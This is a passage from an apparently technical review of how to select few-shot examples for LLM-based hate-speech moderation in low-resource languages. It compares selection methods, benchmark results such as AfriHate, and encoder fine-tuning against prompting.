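- B: 0.5 × 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.97 = −0.045
- C: 0.5 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.075
- D: 0.5 × 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.040
- E: 0.5 × 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.050
- F: 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.010

MMR picks A and C. The second example now shows the model that a post can contain both "thieves" and "hill" without being a violation. The prompt also includes both labels, but only by chance, because the formula ignores labels. Without C in the pool, MMR would have picked E second, and if D had been slightly less repetitive, it would have picked D instead, leaving only HATE labels in the prompt. Because one-sided prompts cause problems, it is safer to run the search separately within each class.

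Which post MMR picks depends on λ. Above 0.74, MMR again picks the near-duplicate B, and at 0.1 it picks F, the post about the phone battery, because F is so unlike A. *Exploring the Role of Diversity in Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2025) limits the second problem by first narrowing the pool to the new post's nearest neighbours and then applying MMR to those. With a shortlist of four posts here, F is excluded before MMR is applied.

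A determinantal point process scores a whole set of examples at once. In a simple version with two examples, the score is the product of their squared similarities to the new post, multiplied by 1 − *s*², where *s* is the similarity between the two examples. The pair A and B scores 0.04, and the pair A and C scores 0.29. *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) introduces CEIL, which trains its encoders so that these scores agree with how much each set helps a language model.

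### Coverage

Coverage methods look for examples that together contain everything in the new text. *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Gardner and Singh, 2023) matches individual words by their embeddings. The method finds the closest word in the chosen examples for each word in the new text, and scores the set by how close these matches are. A second example raises the score only if it matches some words better than the first did. On tasks whose answers have several parts, choosing sets this way scored up to 17 points higher on average than ranking examples individually.

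Kweon and colleagues work with topics instead of words. In their method, TopicK, a small network estimates how strongly each topic figures in the new text and in each pool text. The score of an example is

sum over topics of (weight in new text × weight in example) ÷ (model's accuracy on that topic without examples)

The division favours topics on which the model does badly, and after each pick the method counts only topics that the earlier picks did not cover. Their comparison puts most of the methods described above side by side. These are accuracies for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1:

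| Method | Does one sentence follow from another? | Does a sentence answer a question? | Medical exam questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No examples | 44.1 | 53.7 | 58.3 |
| Random | 46.4 | 72.8 | 59.2 |
| BM25 | 50.8 | 75.7 | 61.6 |
| Similarity | 66.3 | 78.0 | 67.9 |
| CEIL | 67.0 | 78.6 | 68.1 |
| Word coverage | 67.8 | 79.6 | 68.9 |
| TopicK | 68.1 | 81.4 | 70.2 |

The first two tasks, like moderation, are classification with a short list of labels. Most of the gain comes from replacing random selection with similarity selection, which adds between 5 and 20 points. The best coverage method adds another 2 to 3. ConE, which runs the language model on each candidate to see how well it predicts the new text, scored 68.1, 80.1 and 69.0, so the extra runs added little over methods that need less computation. For a small team working in a low-resource language, whether plain similarity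 selection works at all matters more than these refinements.

### Searching over whole sets

The most direct approach is to test sets of examples and keep the ones that work, but a pool of 100 posts contains about 75 million different sets of five. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit, V and colleagues, 2025) treats the search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of pulls between slot machines that look good and ones whose payouts are still uncertain. Here each machine is a set of examples, and a pull means running the model with that set on a few labelled validation texts kept apart from the pool.

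Their algorithm, CASE, works as follows:

1. It sorts the pool into five clusters of similar texts and forms candidate sets by taking one text from each.
2. It keeps a list of the ten sets that currently look best and a second list of five challengers, which it refreshes each round with randomly drawn sets.
3. It finds the closest contest between a leading set and a challenger, and tests the set whose result will do most to settle it. Each test uses 20 validation texts.
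4. It updates its estimates, swaps sets between the lists where needed, and stops when no challenger could plausibly beat a leading set by more than a small margin.

CASE predicts a set's accuracy with a linear formula that multiplies each example's average similarity to the validation texts by a learned weight, then adds the results. Testing one set therefore also helps estimate the accuracy of every other set that shares an example with it, which saves many runs. On school mathematics problems, CASE needed 480 model calls, while an earlier method, EXPLORA, needed 3,619. Because the formula adds up separate contributions, it cannot account for redundancy between examples, although the paper criticises other methods for ignoring how examples interact. The variety in CASE's sets comes mainly from the clusters in the first step.

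On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 scored 67.8% with random examples, 53.1% with similarity selection, 54.4% with MMR and 79.9% with CASE. Similarity selection did much worse than random selection, perhaps because problems with similar stories can need different reasoning. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, the gap between random selection and CASE was far smaller, at 81.0% and 84.5%. The team chose the example sets for GPT-3.5 using a smaller open model, Mistral 7B, so searching for examples does not require paying to run the expensive model.

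A set of examples chosen this way is the same for every new post, so it can be cached and a native speaker can check all of it. The 20 validation texts are a weak point for moderation because, at the rate in the Hindi data described earlier, 20 random posts would contain only two or three hateful ones. The search would need a balanced validation sample and a measure such as macro-F1.

### Prompts with hundreds of examples

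Early models could process only a few thousand tokens (words or word fragments) at once, so a prompt had room for few examples and each one had to be useful. Newer models can process a million or more, and several studies have examined whether selection still matters when the prompt can hold a large share of the available examples.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) compared BM25 with random selection of examples in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, using five English classification datasets with 6 to 151 labels. On Banking-77, which has 77 labels for bank customers' queries, BM25 beat random selection by 51.5 points with one example and by 4.9 points with 1,500. With the longest prompts tested, random selection scored at most 5 points lower than BM25 on any dataset.

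The number of labels probably explains much of the first figure. If the 77 labels are equally common, a single random example has the correct label 1.3% of the time, while the most similar query often does. Moderation has two or three labels, so a prompt can show all of them with a few posts.

Example order also mattered less in long prompts. Shuffling 1,000 examples changed less than half as many answers as shuffling ten. However, grouping examples by label lowered the score by 25.7 points on one dataset with 1,169 examples, so a long moderation prompt should mix hateful and harmless posts throughout.

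*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) compared selection methods on 18 datasets with Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, using 64 examples. Similarity selection was significantly better than random selection in only 5 of 54 tests. At the 95% threshold used, about 3 would be significant by chance if the methods were equally good. The paper's explanation is that 64 examples, however chosen, span over 80% of the space that the whole dataset's embeddings occupy. Similarity selection still did well with few examples.

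The paper concludes that selection hardly matters in this range, but its classification results support this less clearly. Choosing a varied set, with one example from near the centre of each cluster, was significantly better in 6 of 15 classification tests, when about one would be expected by chance. The translation experiments used only three runs per setting, compared with ten for classification, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

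*Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) offers a compromise between a fixed prompt and a fresh search for every input. It combines examples chosen by different criteria in a way that still allows caching. The better of its two versions replaces random examples with ones chosen using cluster centres of the test inputs. With Gemini models, it matched or beat the best selection method with as little as a tenth of the compute.

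### Translation into ten low-resource languages

The strongest recent case for choosing examples carefully comes from translation. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) translated English sentences into ten languages, including Efik, Oro and Ibibio from Nigeria. Each example was an English sentence with its translation. The scores below are averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash on chrF++, which measures how closely the characters and words in a translation match those in a reference translation.

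| Examples | BM25 | Random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 36.7 | 34.4 |
| 50 | 40.3 | 37.5 |
| 250 | 41.2 | 40.2 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 41.7 |

Fifty retrieved examples did as well as 250 random ones. This also held with GPT-4.1, where the average score across the ten languages was 35.7 with 50 retrieved examples and 34.8 with 250 random ones. The last row of the table is of little use for comparing the selection methods, because the pool had only 1,012 sentences and both methods used nearly all of them.

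Translating 997 sentences with 250 examples in each prompt cost $2 to $3 with Gemini for most languages in Latin script, and up to $12 for Tamazight in its own script, Tifinagh. A moderation system with prompts of similar length would cost roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per million posts, and prompts a fifth as long would save most of that.

These results fit fairly well with those of *Revisiting In-Context Learning*, which also included translation into three low-resource languages, despite an apparent contradiction. In both, selecting examples helps less as the prompt grows. Half of the translation tests in *Revisiting* were into Spanish, French and German, which the models already knew well, and Lu, Jhajj and colleagues found that the gain depends heavily on the language. With 50 examples, BM25 added 7.2 points for Oro, where Gemini scored only 13.6 without examples, and 0.6 for Mauritian Creole,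 where it scored 55.4 without them.

Studies disagree more about whether extra examples help translation. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) found steady gains for classification but no clear trend for translation. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (Salim, Carlin and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on Javanese and Sundanese. Translation quality levelled off at around 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of examples and fell near the models' limit of a million tokens, sometimes below the score with no examples. Differences between models may partly explain these results, since Gemini and GPT-4.1 kept improving in most of the ten languages, while the open models sometimes failed at 500 examples or more. All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may handle long prompts better.

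### From translation to classification

An example can help a model translate by supplying parts of the output, but it cannot help a classifier this way. A model translating a sentence about valves into Oro needs the Oro word for "valve", and a retrieved sentence pair may contain it. Rubin and colleagues' experiment with formal commands gives a rough measure of this effect. They found that 84.5% of the model's outputs reused the structure of an answer in the prompt. Those outputs were right 71.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for the rest. A moderation model has no structure to reuse, because its whole output is HATE or OK.

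The nearest equivalent is a post whose label depends on a term the model does not know, such as a local nickname for a clan. A labelled post with the same nickname supplies the missing information, and BM25 would rank it highly because the word is rare. If this is the main mechanism, retrieval should help a great deal on posts with unfamiliar terms and very little on the rest, and an average over a test set would hide the difference. However, tasks with few labels can still show larger gains. Similarity selection added 20 points on the three-label task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

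The translation result is also limited because Lu, Jhajj and colleagues ran BM25 on the English half of each pair, expecting word matching in the low-resource languages to be unreliable. A moderation system has no English half to search, since the new post and the pool are both in the low-resource language, and that language's spelling variants and code-mixing make the search harder.

Another result, on the source of the examples, should carry over to moderation more easily. On test sentences from Wikipedia, the score for Oro was 22.8 with 50 examples retrieved from the Bible and 31.6 with 50 random examples from the same domain as the test sentences. For Efik, the source made little difference. Where the source does matter, using posts from the same platform helps more than searching carefully through text from elsewhere.

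### Embeddings for languages with little text

Similarity selection depends on the encoder placing posts with similar meanings close together, which it learns to do from text. If its training text included little of a language, the encoder splits words into fragments whose meanings it has not learned well, and the distances tend to reflect superficial features such as length, punctuation or borrowed English words. The search still returns a nearest post, with no indication that the match is meaningless.

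In *Bootstrapping Embeddings for Low Resource Languages*, Basoz, Horne and Opper (2026) tested two multilingual encoders, XLM-R and mmBERT, before and after further training. They measured the rank correlation between each encoder's similarity scores for pairs of sentences and people's ratings of how similar those pairs were, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Training of the encoder | XLM-R, Hindi | XLM-R, Hausa | mmBERT, Hindi | mmBERT, Hausa |
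| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original | 52.7 | 4.1 | 63.8 | 21.7 |
| English sentence pairs rated by people | 77.4 | 48.2 | 77.7 | 29.4 |
| Synthetic data from Hausa or Hindi sentences | 78.0 | 58.4 | 79.5 | 56.1 |

For Hausa, a language with tens of millions of speakers, XLM-R without further training is close to useless, and using it to select examples by similarity would amount to random selection with extra computation. The second row is closer to what people use, since ready-made embedding models have had some kind of further training. Hausa still trails Hindi by 29 points with one encoder and 48 with the other.

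The synthetic data in the last row needs no labels in the target language. A language model reads a Hausa sentence and writes two English ones, the first following from it and the second contradicting it. The encoder then learns to place the Hausa sentence near the first and away from the second. Training mmBERT on about 275,000 synthetic examples nearly doubled its Hausa score compared with training it on English pairs.

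Scores for different languages are not strictly comparable, because each language has its own test sentences. Indonesian, which has far more text online than Hausa, stayed at about 50 or lower with almost every method. Comparing scores within one language is safer, and for Hausa they depended heavily on the choice of encoder and training.

Even with a good embedding, similarity between comments may not reflect whether they are hateful. In *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task*, Vaičiukynas, Danėnas and colleagues (2026) tested six recent multilingual encoders on comments in Lithuanian, Russian and English. Classifiers trained on embeddings of labelled comments reached accuracies of up to 81% in Lithuanian, 92% in Russian and 77% in English, so the embeddings do contain information about hate. But a method that learned from only one class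 and flagged whatever looked unusual did much worse in every language. A trained classifier can find the few directions in the embedding that separate hate from the rest, while cosine similarity uses all of them, and most relate to topic and style.

Before spending money on prompts, a team can cheaply check whether neighbours are informative by predicting each post's label from a vote among its five nearest neighbours in the pool. If macro-F1 is no better than with shuffled labels, the neighbours carry no information about the rule, though they may still help a little, as the general encoder's did in the film-review test. A native speaker can also read a few dozen of the matches and quickly tell whether the encoder is matching meanings or only spellings.

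## Benchmarks across many languages: what adding examples does

The researchers who tested few-shot moderation in the most languages varied the number of examples but reported little about how they chose them. Their results can show whether examples help and when adding more stops helping, but not which examples to use.

### The first five examples and the next fifteen

In the widest test, AfriHate, Muhammad and colleagues asked GPT-4o and nine open models to label tweets in 15 African languages as hate, abusive or neutral, with 0, 5, 10 or 20 examples in the prompt. One of their five prompt wordings asked the model to explain its reasoning before answering. The scores below, which the paper presents as macro-F1, are out of 100 and averaged over the 15 languages.

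| Model | 0 examples | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 62.7 | 68.7 | 70.5 | 71.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.0 | 57.4 | 58.0 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.2 | 55.4 | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.6 | 52.9 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| Aya 23 35B | 19.2 | 46.3 | 47.7 | 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.1 | 39.4 | 40.5 | 42.1 |
| SetFit (not prompting) | 37.4 | 43.2 | 46.2 | 53.0 |

(The paper's text gives slightly different averages, such as 61.9 and 70.8 for GPT-4o with 0 and 20 examples.)

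Most of the gain comes from the first five examples. They add 20 points for Gemma 2 27B, and the next fifteen add 1.5. GPT-4o starts much higher and gains 6 points from the first five and 3 from the rest.

SetFit, in the last row, uses the labelled posts to train a small sentence encoder to place posts with the same label close together. A classifier then predicts labels from the encoder's embeddings. SetFit gains 10 points between 5 and 20 examples, and at 20 it scores higher than Aya and Mistral. A team that can only run a weak language model may get better results by training SetFit on its 20 labelled posts than by putting them in a prompt.

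Results in some languages differ from the averages. In Moroccan Arabic, going from 5 to 20 examples lowered the scores of Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B and Aya by 3.5 to 4.9 points, but raised GPT-4o's by 2.6. In Somali, GPT-4o's score fell from 63.4 with no examples to 59.3 with five, then rose to 66.4 with twenty.

Muhammad and colleagues don't explain how they picked the examples, or whether the number of examples is a total or a count per class. The Somali dip could come from an unlucky set of examples, and the published results don't rule that out.

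### A model that called everything hate

Mistral must have labelled nearly every tweet as hate in the zero-shot test, which would explain its suspiciously low score of 13. A model that labelled every tweet as hate would have an accuracy close to the share of hateful tweets in the dataset, which is 11.1% in Nigerian Pidgin and 45.6% in Oromo. Mistral's accuracy on the test tweets was 11.1% in Pidgin and 45.4% in Oromo. Such a model would have a macro-F1 of 6.7 in Pidgin and 20.9 in Oromo, and Mistral scored 6.8 and 20.8.

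A few non-hateful tweets in the prompt would discourage this, whether or not the model understood them. Mistral's 26-point gain from five examples is therefore weak evidence that it learned to distinguish abuse from hate. It may mostly have learned to use all three labels, and perhaps the answer format.

Five examples raised Mistral's score in Twi from 8.4 to 32.0. But labelling every test tweet "abusive" would score up to 28, since at most 71% of them are abusive. Mistral seems to have switched from giving one label to nearly every tweet to giving nearly every tweet a different label that scores better.

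The larger models did more than give the same answer every time. Gemma 2 27B reached 78 in Swahili with five examples, far above what any constant answer would score. The shuffled-label check described earlier could help show whether the examples taught the model something about Swahili hate speech or only helped it use what it already knew, but Muhammad and colleagues do not report one.

### Which of the scores are macro-F1

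AfriHate compares prompting with AfroXLMR-76L, an encoder built for African languages. Muhammad and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on the training tweets of all 15 languages together, and it averaged 78.2, compared with 71.7 for GPT-4o with 20 examples. They call both figures macro-F1, but the first is probably a different metric, and the second may be too.

The evidence on the encoder comes from a second table, which gives F1 for each class. In Yorùbá, the encoder trained on that language alone scored 84.2 on abusive tweets, 6.9 on hateful ones and 81.0 on neutral ones. The plain average of these scores is 57.4, but the main table gives 72.4. The main table averages five training runs and the second table covers only one, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 15 points. Weighting the classes by size gives about 73, and the same calculation comes close to the main table's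 figures for Twi, Tigrinya and Somali. So the 78.2 looks like a weighted score, which poor performance on a rare class barely lowers.

On Igbo tweets with no examples, GPT-4o's reported macro-F1 is 68.8 and its accuracy is 44.2%, which can hardly both be right. Most likely, the GPT-4o rows in the two tables were swapped. If so, its average macro-F1 with 0, 5, 10 and 20 examples is 47.4, 64.4, 66.2 and 66.3, and the first five examples add 17 points instead of 6. The Somali loss also becomes a gain, from 38.5 to 56.2. Either way, a large early gain is followed by a small one, but the Somali result is not reliable evidence that examples can do harm.

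(The open models' scores have a smaller fault. Their Swahili figures in the main table are nearly all accuracies, which raises their averages by less than a point.)

The per-class table is the safest basis for comparison because anyone can recompute its averages. In that table, the encoder trained on all the languages averages 74.3, while GPT-4o averages 68.0 with 20 examples and a single prompt wording. The encoder leads in 12 of the 15 languages, though by less than a point in Nigerian Pidgin.

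A later experiment supports a lower figure for the encoders. In *AfroXLMR-Social*, Belay, Azime and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned AfroXLMR, an earlier model in the same family, on 14 of the AfriHate languages and got an average macro-F1 of 65.2. Muhammad and colleagues reported 76.2 for the same model. The two teams trained the model differently, so the measure may not fully explain the gap.

### Languages with few hateful posts

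GPT-4o wins in three languages (Yorùbá, Algerian Arabic and Somali) and is far better at detecting hate in all three. The table compares F1 on the hate class alone for these and three other languages.

| Language | Hateful tweets in the dataset | Encoder trained on all 15 languages | GPT-4o, 20 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yorùbá | 150 | 11.8 | 53.0 |
| Algerian Arabic | 162 | 56.0 | 71.4 |
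| Somali | 388 | 32.9 | 44.9 |
| isiZulu | 147 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| isiXhosa | 210 | 72.0 | 38.5 |
| Hausa | 343 | 72.8 | 40.8 |

(The paper's table of class sizes lists 162 under Moroccan Arabic, but the totals show that the two Arabic columns have changed places.)

Muhammad and colleagues put at least 100 tweets of each class into every test set. That left at most 50 hateful Yorùbá tweets for training and tuning, and the encoder learned almost nothing from them. The researchers suggest that prompting may be the better choice where the hate class has too little training data.

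isiZulu has even fewer hateful tweets than Yorùbá, yet the encoder does very well on them. Nearly all the isiZulu targets of hate are ethnic, so a few dozen examples may cover most of what the encoder needs. The Yorùbá targets are spread over ethnicity, politics, religion, gender and a large "other" category. The number of labelled posts is therefore a poor guide to how well the encoder will do without some idea of how varied the posts are.

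It's also unclear whether the examples gave GPT-4o its advantage in Yorùbá. Its overall score there was already 75.2 with no examples and rose only to 77.1 with twenty. If Muhammad and colleagues drew the examples at random, about 78% of the twenty-example prompts would have contained no hateful tweets. Either they balanced the classes or GPT-4o relied mostly on what it had learned in training.

Unlabelled text may be another remedy. Belay and colleagues trained AfroXLMR further on 3.56 million unlabelled sentences from X and news sites in 14 African languages before fine-tuning it. The average score rose from 65.2 to 69.8, and the Yorùbá score rose from 53.4 to 77.9. Better results on a rare class therefore don't always require more annotation.

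### Eight languages with more text

AfriHate's languages have little text and few labels. Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, tested eight languages that have much more text: Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic, French, Italian, German and Turkish. They gave four open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, one, three or five examples per class, so ten posts at most. Hateful and harmless examples alternated in the prompt. They say they "retrieve" the examples from the training set but don't describe how, so they could have chosen them by similarity, at random or in some other way.

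They ran the models on real posts and, in every language except Turkish, on Multilingual HateCheck, a set of short constructed posts. Each figure below is the best macro-F1 that any combination of model and prompt achieved, shown next to the score of the better of two fine-tuned encoders.

| Language | Real posts: encoder | Zero-shot | Few-shot | HateCheck: encoder | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
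| Spanish | 82.8 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 86.4 | 87.4 |
| Portuguese | 73.2 | 73.4 | 73.7 | 58.9 | 83.4 | 86.6 |
| Hindi | 59.2 | 53.8 | 54.9 | 24.9 | 66.0 | 65.9 |
| Arabic | 70.3 | 70.6 | 67.4 | 25.5 | 70.4 | 71.9 |
| French | 51.6 | 55.6 | 52.2 | 26.6 | 84.6 | 84.4 |
| Italian | 79.7 | 75.9 | 76.6 | 54.1 | 78.5 | 84.2 |
| German | 80.4 | 67.5 | 77.6 | 74.4 | 83.3 | 89.7 |
| Turkish | 92.7 | 76.2 | 81.8 | – | – | – |

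On real posts, examples raised the best score in six languages and lowered it in two, for an average gain of 1.9 points. German gained 10 points and French lost 3.4. The French loss means little, since 11% of the French tweets are hateful, so a model that flagged nothing would score 47, and none of the methods, including the encoders, does much better.

The average hides a difference between models. Llama's best score rose with examples in seven of the eight languages, and Qwen's in only four.

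On HateCheck the language models score far higher than the encoders, but their lead is nearly as large without examples. Adding examples raised the best score by 2.5 points on average. In Hindi, Arabic and French the encoders, like the Arabic encoder of Röttger and colleagues, barely beat a model that never flags a post, so part of the gap comes from their poor performance on this kind of text. Leakage may also contribute, because the sentences and labels of Multilingual HateCheck have been public since 2022 and the language models may have been trained on them.

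### Prompt wording and stray answers

Ghorbanpour and colleagues conclude that prompt design matters a lot, and their Spanish results seem to support this. With five examples per class, Llama scored 47.9 on real posts with a plain instruction and 68.9 with one that lists three steps. When the wording stayed the same, going from one example per class to five never changed its score by more than 5 points.

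The instruction with the steps is a "chain-of-thought" prompt, which normally has the model write out its reasoning. The steps were to find the target, check whether the attack concerns a protected characteristic, and decide. Here the model could write only ten tokens and had to answer yes or no, so the steps worked as a longer definition of hate speech.

The individual scores fall into two groups, which is odd, and the lower group is about two-thirds of the higher one. In Portuguese, two scores were almost exactly one third lower with five examples per class than with three. Qwen, given a definition, went from 71.4 to 47.6, and Llama, with the plain wording, went from 86.6 to 57.5 on HateCheck.

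A scoring quirk would explain this. A model told to answer yes or no will occasionally write something else, and common scoring software treats the unexpected answer as a third class. That class has an F1 of zero, and macro-F1 then averages over three classes instead of two, so one stray answer in 2,000 can cut the score by a third. Ghorbanpour and colleagues don't mention the problem, so this is an inference from the numbers, but the ratio appears repeatedly in their full results.

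If it is right, the plain prompt's score in Spanish would be 71.8 (47.9 × 1.5), making it the best of the five wordings instead of one of the worst.

The German gain would also shrink. The best zero-shot score on real German posts was 50.2 for both Llama and Qwen, and the 67.5 in the table comes from a third model, Aya-101. With examples, Llama reached 75.2 and Qwen 77.6. But 50.2 is two-thirds of 75.3, so the examples may have done little more than stop the stray answers.

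Valid answers are useful, but there are easier ways to get them from a model than collecting labelled German posts. A program can restrict the model to the two permitted words or compare the probabilities of yes and no. A study of what models learn about a rule from examples should use one of these methods first, or at least report how many answers were unusable.

### Picking the best prompt afterwards

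Each prompting score in the eight-language table is the best of several results. For Spanish, Ghorbanpour and colleagues tried 14 zero-shot wordings and five few-shot ones on several models and kept the highest score. They do not describe a separate set of posts for making this choice, so they seem to have made it on the test posts. The encoders had no comparable advantage, since their scores are averages over five training runs.

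This overstates prompting's performance, but perhaps not by much. With 2,000 test posts and a score around 70, chance moves a result by about one point either way. If ten prompts were equally good, the highest-scoring one would score about one and a half points above its true level, and less than that in practice because all the prompts are tested on the same posts. That is enough to erase prompting's lead over the encoders in Portuguese and Arabic, which is half a point or less, but not to affect the comparison in Spanish or Turkish, where the gap is more than 10 points.

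The bias also works against few-shot prompting, because the zero-shot maximum comes from nearly three times as many wordings.

A moderator starting on a new language with no labelled posts can't tell which prompt works best, so the average score across prompts is a better forecast than the highest score. Across all its prompt wordings, Llama averaged 55 in Spanish with no examples and 60 with five per class. Muhammad and colleagues report averages over five wordings, which are closer to these figures and shouldn't be compared with the maxima in the eight-language table.

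### When fine-tuning overtakes prompting

Ghorbanpour and colleagues tested how many labelled posts a team needs before training an encoder works better than prompting. They trained XLM-T, a multilingual encoder pretrained on 198 million tweets, on between 10 and 2,000 posts and compared it with the best prompt.

| Language | Labelled posts at which the encoder catches up |
| --- | --- |
| Spanish | 100–200 |
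| Hindi | 300–400 |
| German | 600–700 |
| Portuguese, Arabic, French, Italian | Prompting still level or ahead at 2,000 |

These numbers depend on the encoder as much as on the language. Röttger and colleagues' Arabic encoder, described earlier, reached 72 with 2,000 posts, higher than the best Arabic prompt here. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different test samples. Still, a good single-language encoder might well overtake prompting in Arabic with more than 1,000 posts. In French, the crossover means little because neither method works.

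The count also leaves out some of the labels that prompting used. Finding the best Hindi prompt took 2,000 labelled test posts, while the encoder needed 300 to 400 labelled posts to match it. A team with 300 labelled posts would have to divide them among examples, a sample for comparing prompts and a final test, and would probably choose a worse prompt than the one in the table.

AfriHate adds a few data points for languages with less text. GPT-4o beat the encoders in Algerian Arabic, which has only 716 training tweets, and also in Somali, with 3,174, and Yorùbá, with 3,336. It lost in Swahili, which has 14,760. The Somali and Yorùbá sets contain few hateful posts, so the number of hateful posts may predict better than the total number of posts when encoders overtake a prompted model. isiZulu doesn't fit this pattern. A stronger prompted model would push the crossover higher, and both Llama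 8B and GPT-4o date from 2024.

### Tests in which examples did not help

The earliest multilingual test found no benefit from adding examples. In *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*, Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues (2021) trained XGLM, a 7.5-billion-parameter model, on 30 languages and tested it on hate speech in English, Italian, Portuguese, Polish and Spanish. Each test set had 500 hateful tweets and 500 harmless ones, so guessing would get 50%. For each tweet, the model judged whether a word like "racist" or one like "normal" better completed the phrase "The sentence is".

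Adding four random examples to the prompt lowered XGLM's average accuracy over five draws from 60.4% to 50.7% in Italian and from 53.1% to 50.7% in Spanish. Accuracy rose in Portuguese and Polish but stayed below 57%. A 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, tested the same way, got worse in all five languages tested.

The examples changed how often XGLM flagged a tweet without helping it tell hateful tweets from harmless ones. Without examples, it caught 95.8% of the hateful Spanish tweets at an overall accuracy of 53.1%, so it must have flagged nearly all the harmless ones too. With four examples, it caught 19.5%, and its accuracy was still close to chance. When Lin and colleagues gave a single example, the models tended to copy its label.

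The same paper has one of the few multilingual results on how to choose examples, although the task is deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With 24 examples, drawing eight from each of the three classes gave an average of 48.7% over 15 languages, compared with 47.0% when all 24 were drawn at random. Balancing the classes improved results in every language and made them vary less from one draw to the next. The gain is small, but balancing takes no extra work once the posts have labels.

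Five years later, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) also found no gain from examples, this time with a much better model. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, they tested Qwen3-4B, a small instruction-tuned model, on English hate speech datasets. They report no few-shot scores because they could not write a few-shot prompt that matched their zero-shot one. Without figures, readers can't judge how close the few-shot prompts came or how many were tried. Qwen3-4B already follows a yes-or-no instruction fairly well in English, and they cleaned up variants such as "Yes." before scoring, so examples could do little to improve the answer format. That fits the explanation suggested above for the German gain.

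Dementieva and Fraser also worked on the eight-language study, so the two papers aren't fully independent. Both papers cite the same 2023 experiment on English hate speech, but one describes it as finding that few-shot prompts help, and the other as finding that they do worse than zero-shot prompts.

Edman and colleagues did improve the model by fine-tuning it on about 650,000 examples from 36 English datasets, which raised its average score over 17 tasks from 50.4 to 70.3. GPT-5-mini without examples scored 55.3. In other languages, the fully fine-tuned model was worse at classification than the original. A version trained on only 1,000 examples from each dataset was competitive there and generally better on HateCheck.

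### Newer models

No results for 2026 models on AfriHate seem to have appeared. Belay and colleagues took their language-model scores from AfroBench, a leaderboard for 64 languages. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, lead on its page, McGill NLP's *How Good are Large Language Models on African Languages?* The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (October 2026) still covers Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4.1. Test sets are appearing faster than results from current models. For instance, *SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends functional tests to low-resource languages of Southeast Asia.

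Newer models probably handle these languages better. In the October report, Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, isiZulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. A model that already interprets posts correctly and answers as instructed has less to gain from the kind of help that raised Mistral's score by 26 points. Any remaining benefit would have to come from what the examples show about the rule, and for that purpose the choice of examples should matter more than their number.

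Models still have much to learn from such examples. In *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (November 2026) tested existing moderation systems, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, on gender-based abuse in Swahili, Levantine Arabic and African French. The posts came from community tip lines and keyword searches on X, and native speakers who identify as women labelled 3,022 of them. The systems missed much of the abuse. They had trouble with covert forms in all three languages, and error rates were markedly higher in Swahili, even though Swahili was GPT-4o's best language on AfriHate. Fine-tuning on data that included the new labels improved detection. The kind of abuse may explain the difference between the two Swahili results more than the language does, since AfriHate's tweets came largely from searches for hateful and abusive keywords, which covert abuse often lacks.

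## Tests in a single language: Roman Urdu, Hindi and Bengali

Researchers who study one language can test far more posts in it than a benchmark covering fifteen languages can. In the largest such test, on Roman Urdu, ten examples improved results by nearly 19 points.

### Ten examples and 72,771 comments

Zubair and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 twice on 72,771 social media comments. The first run used only an instruction, and the second added five toxic and five non-toxic examples. They split the comments into 728 batches of 100, scored each batch and averaged the scores.

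| | No examples | Ten examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 72.3% | 91.0% |
| Precision | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Recall | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Highest F1 in any batch | 0.83 | 0.95 |

The reported precision, recall and F1 are consistent with each other if they are averages over the two classes. They then imply that, in a typical batch of 18 toxic and 82 harmless comments, GPT-3.5 without examples caught 17 of the toxic comments but also flagged about 27 harmless ones. With examples, it caught 16 and wrongly flagged 7. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from flagging fewer harmless comments. A stricter instruction might have achieved some of that without examples, but the study did not test one.

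The figures in the paper's abstract differ from those in its tables. According to the abstract, few-shot prompting raises the F1 of Mistral-7B from 0.56 to 0.67, and a "mixed prompt", which combines fixed text with trainable vectors, reaches 0.87. But the paper describes no few-shot test of Mistral. In the tables, 0.67 is GPT-3.5's score without examples, and the best mixed prompt scores 0.69 with multilingual BERT. The 0.56 comes from an earlier paper by the same team. The tables are the better source because they match the paper's description of its experiments.

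### Examples drawn from the scored comments

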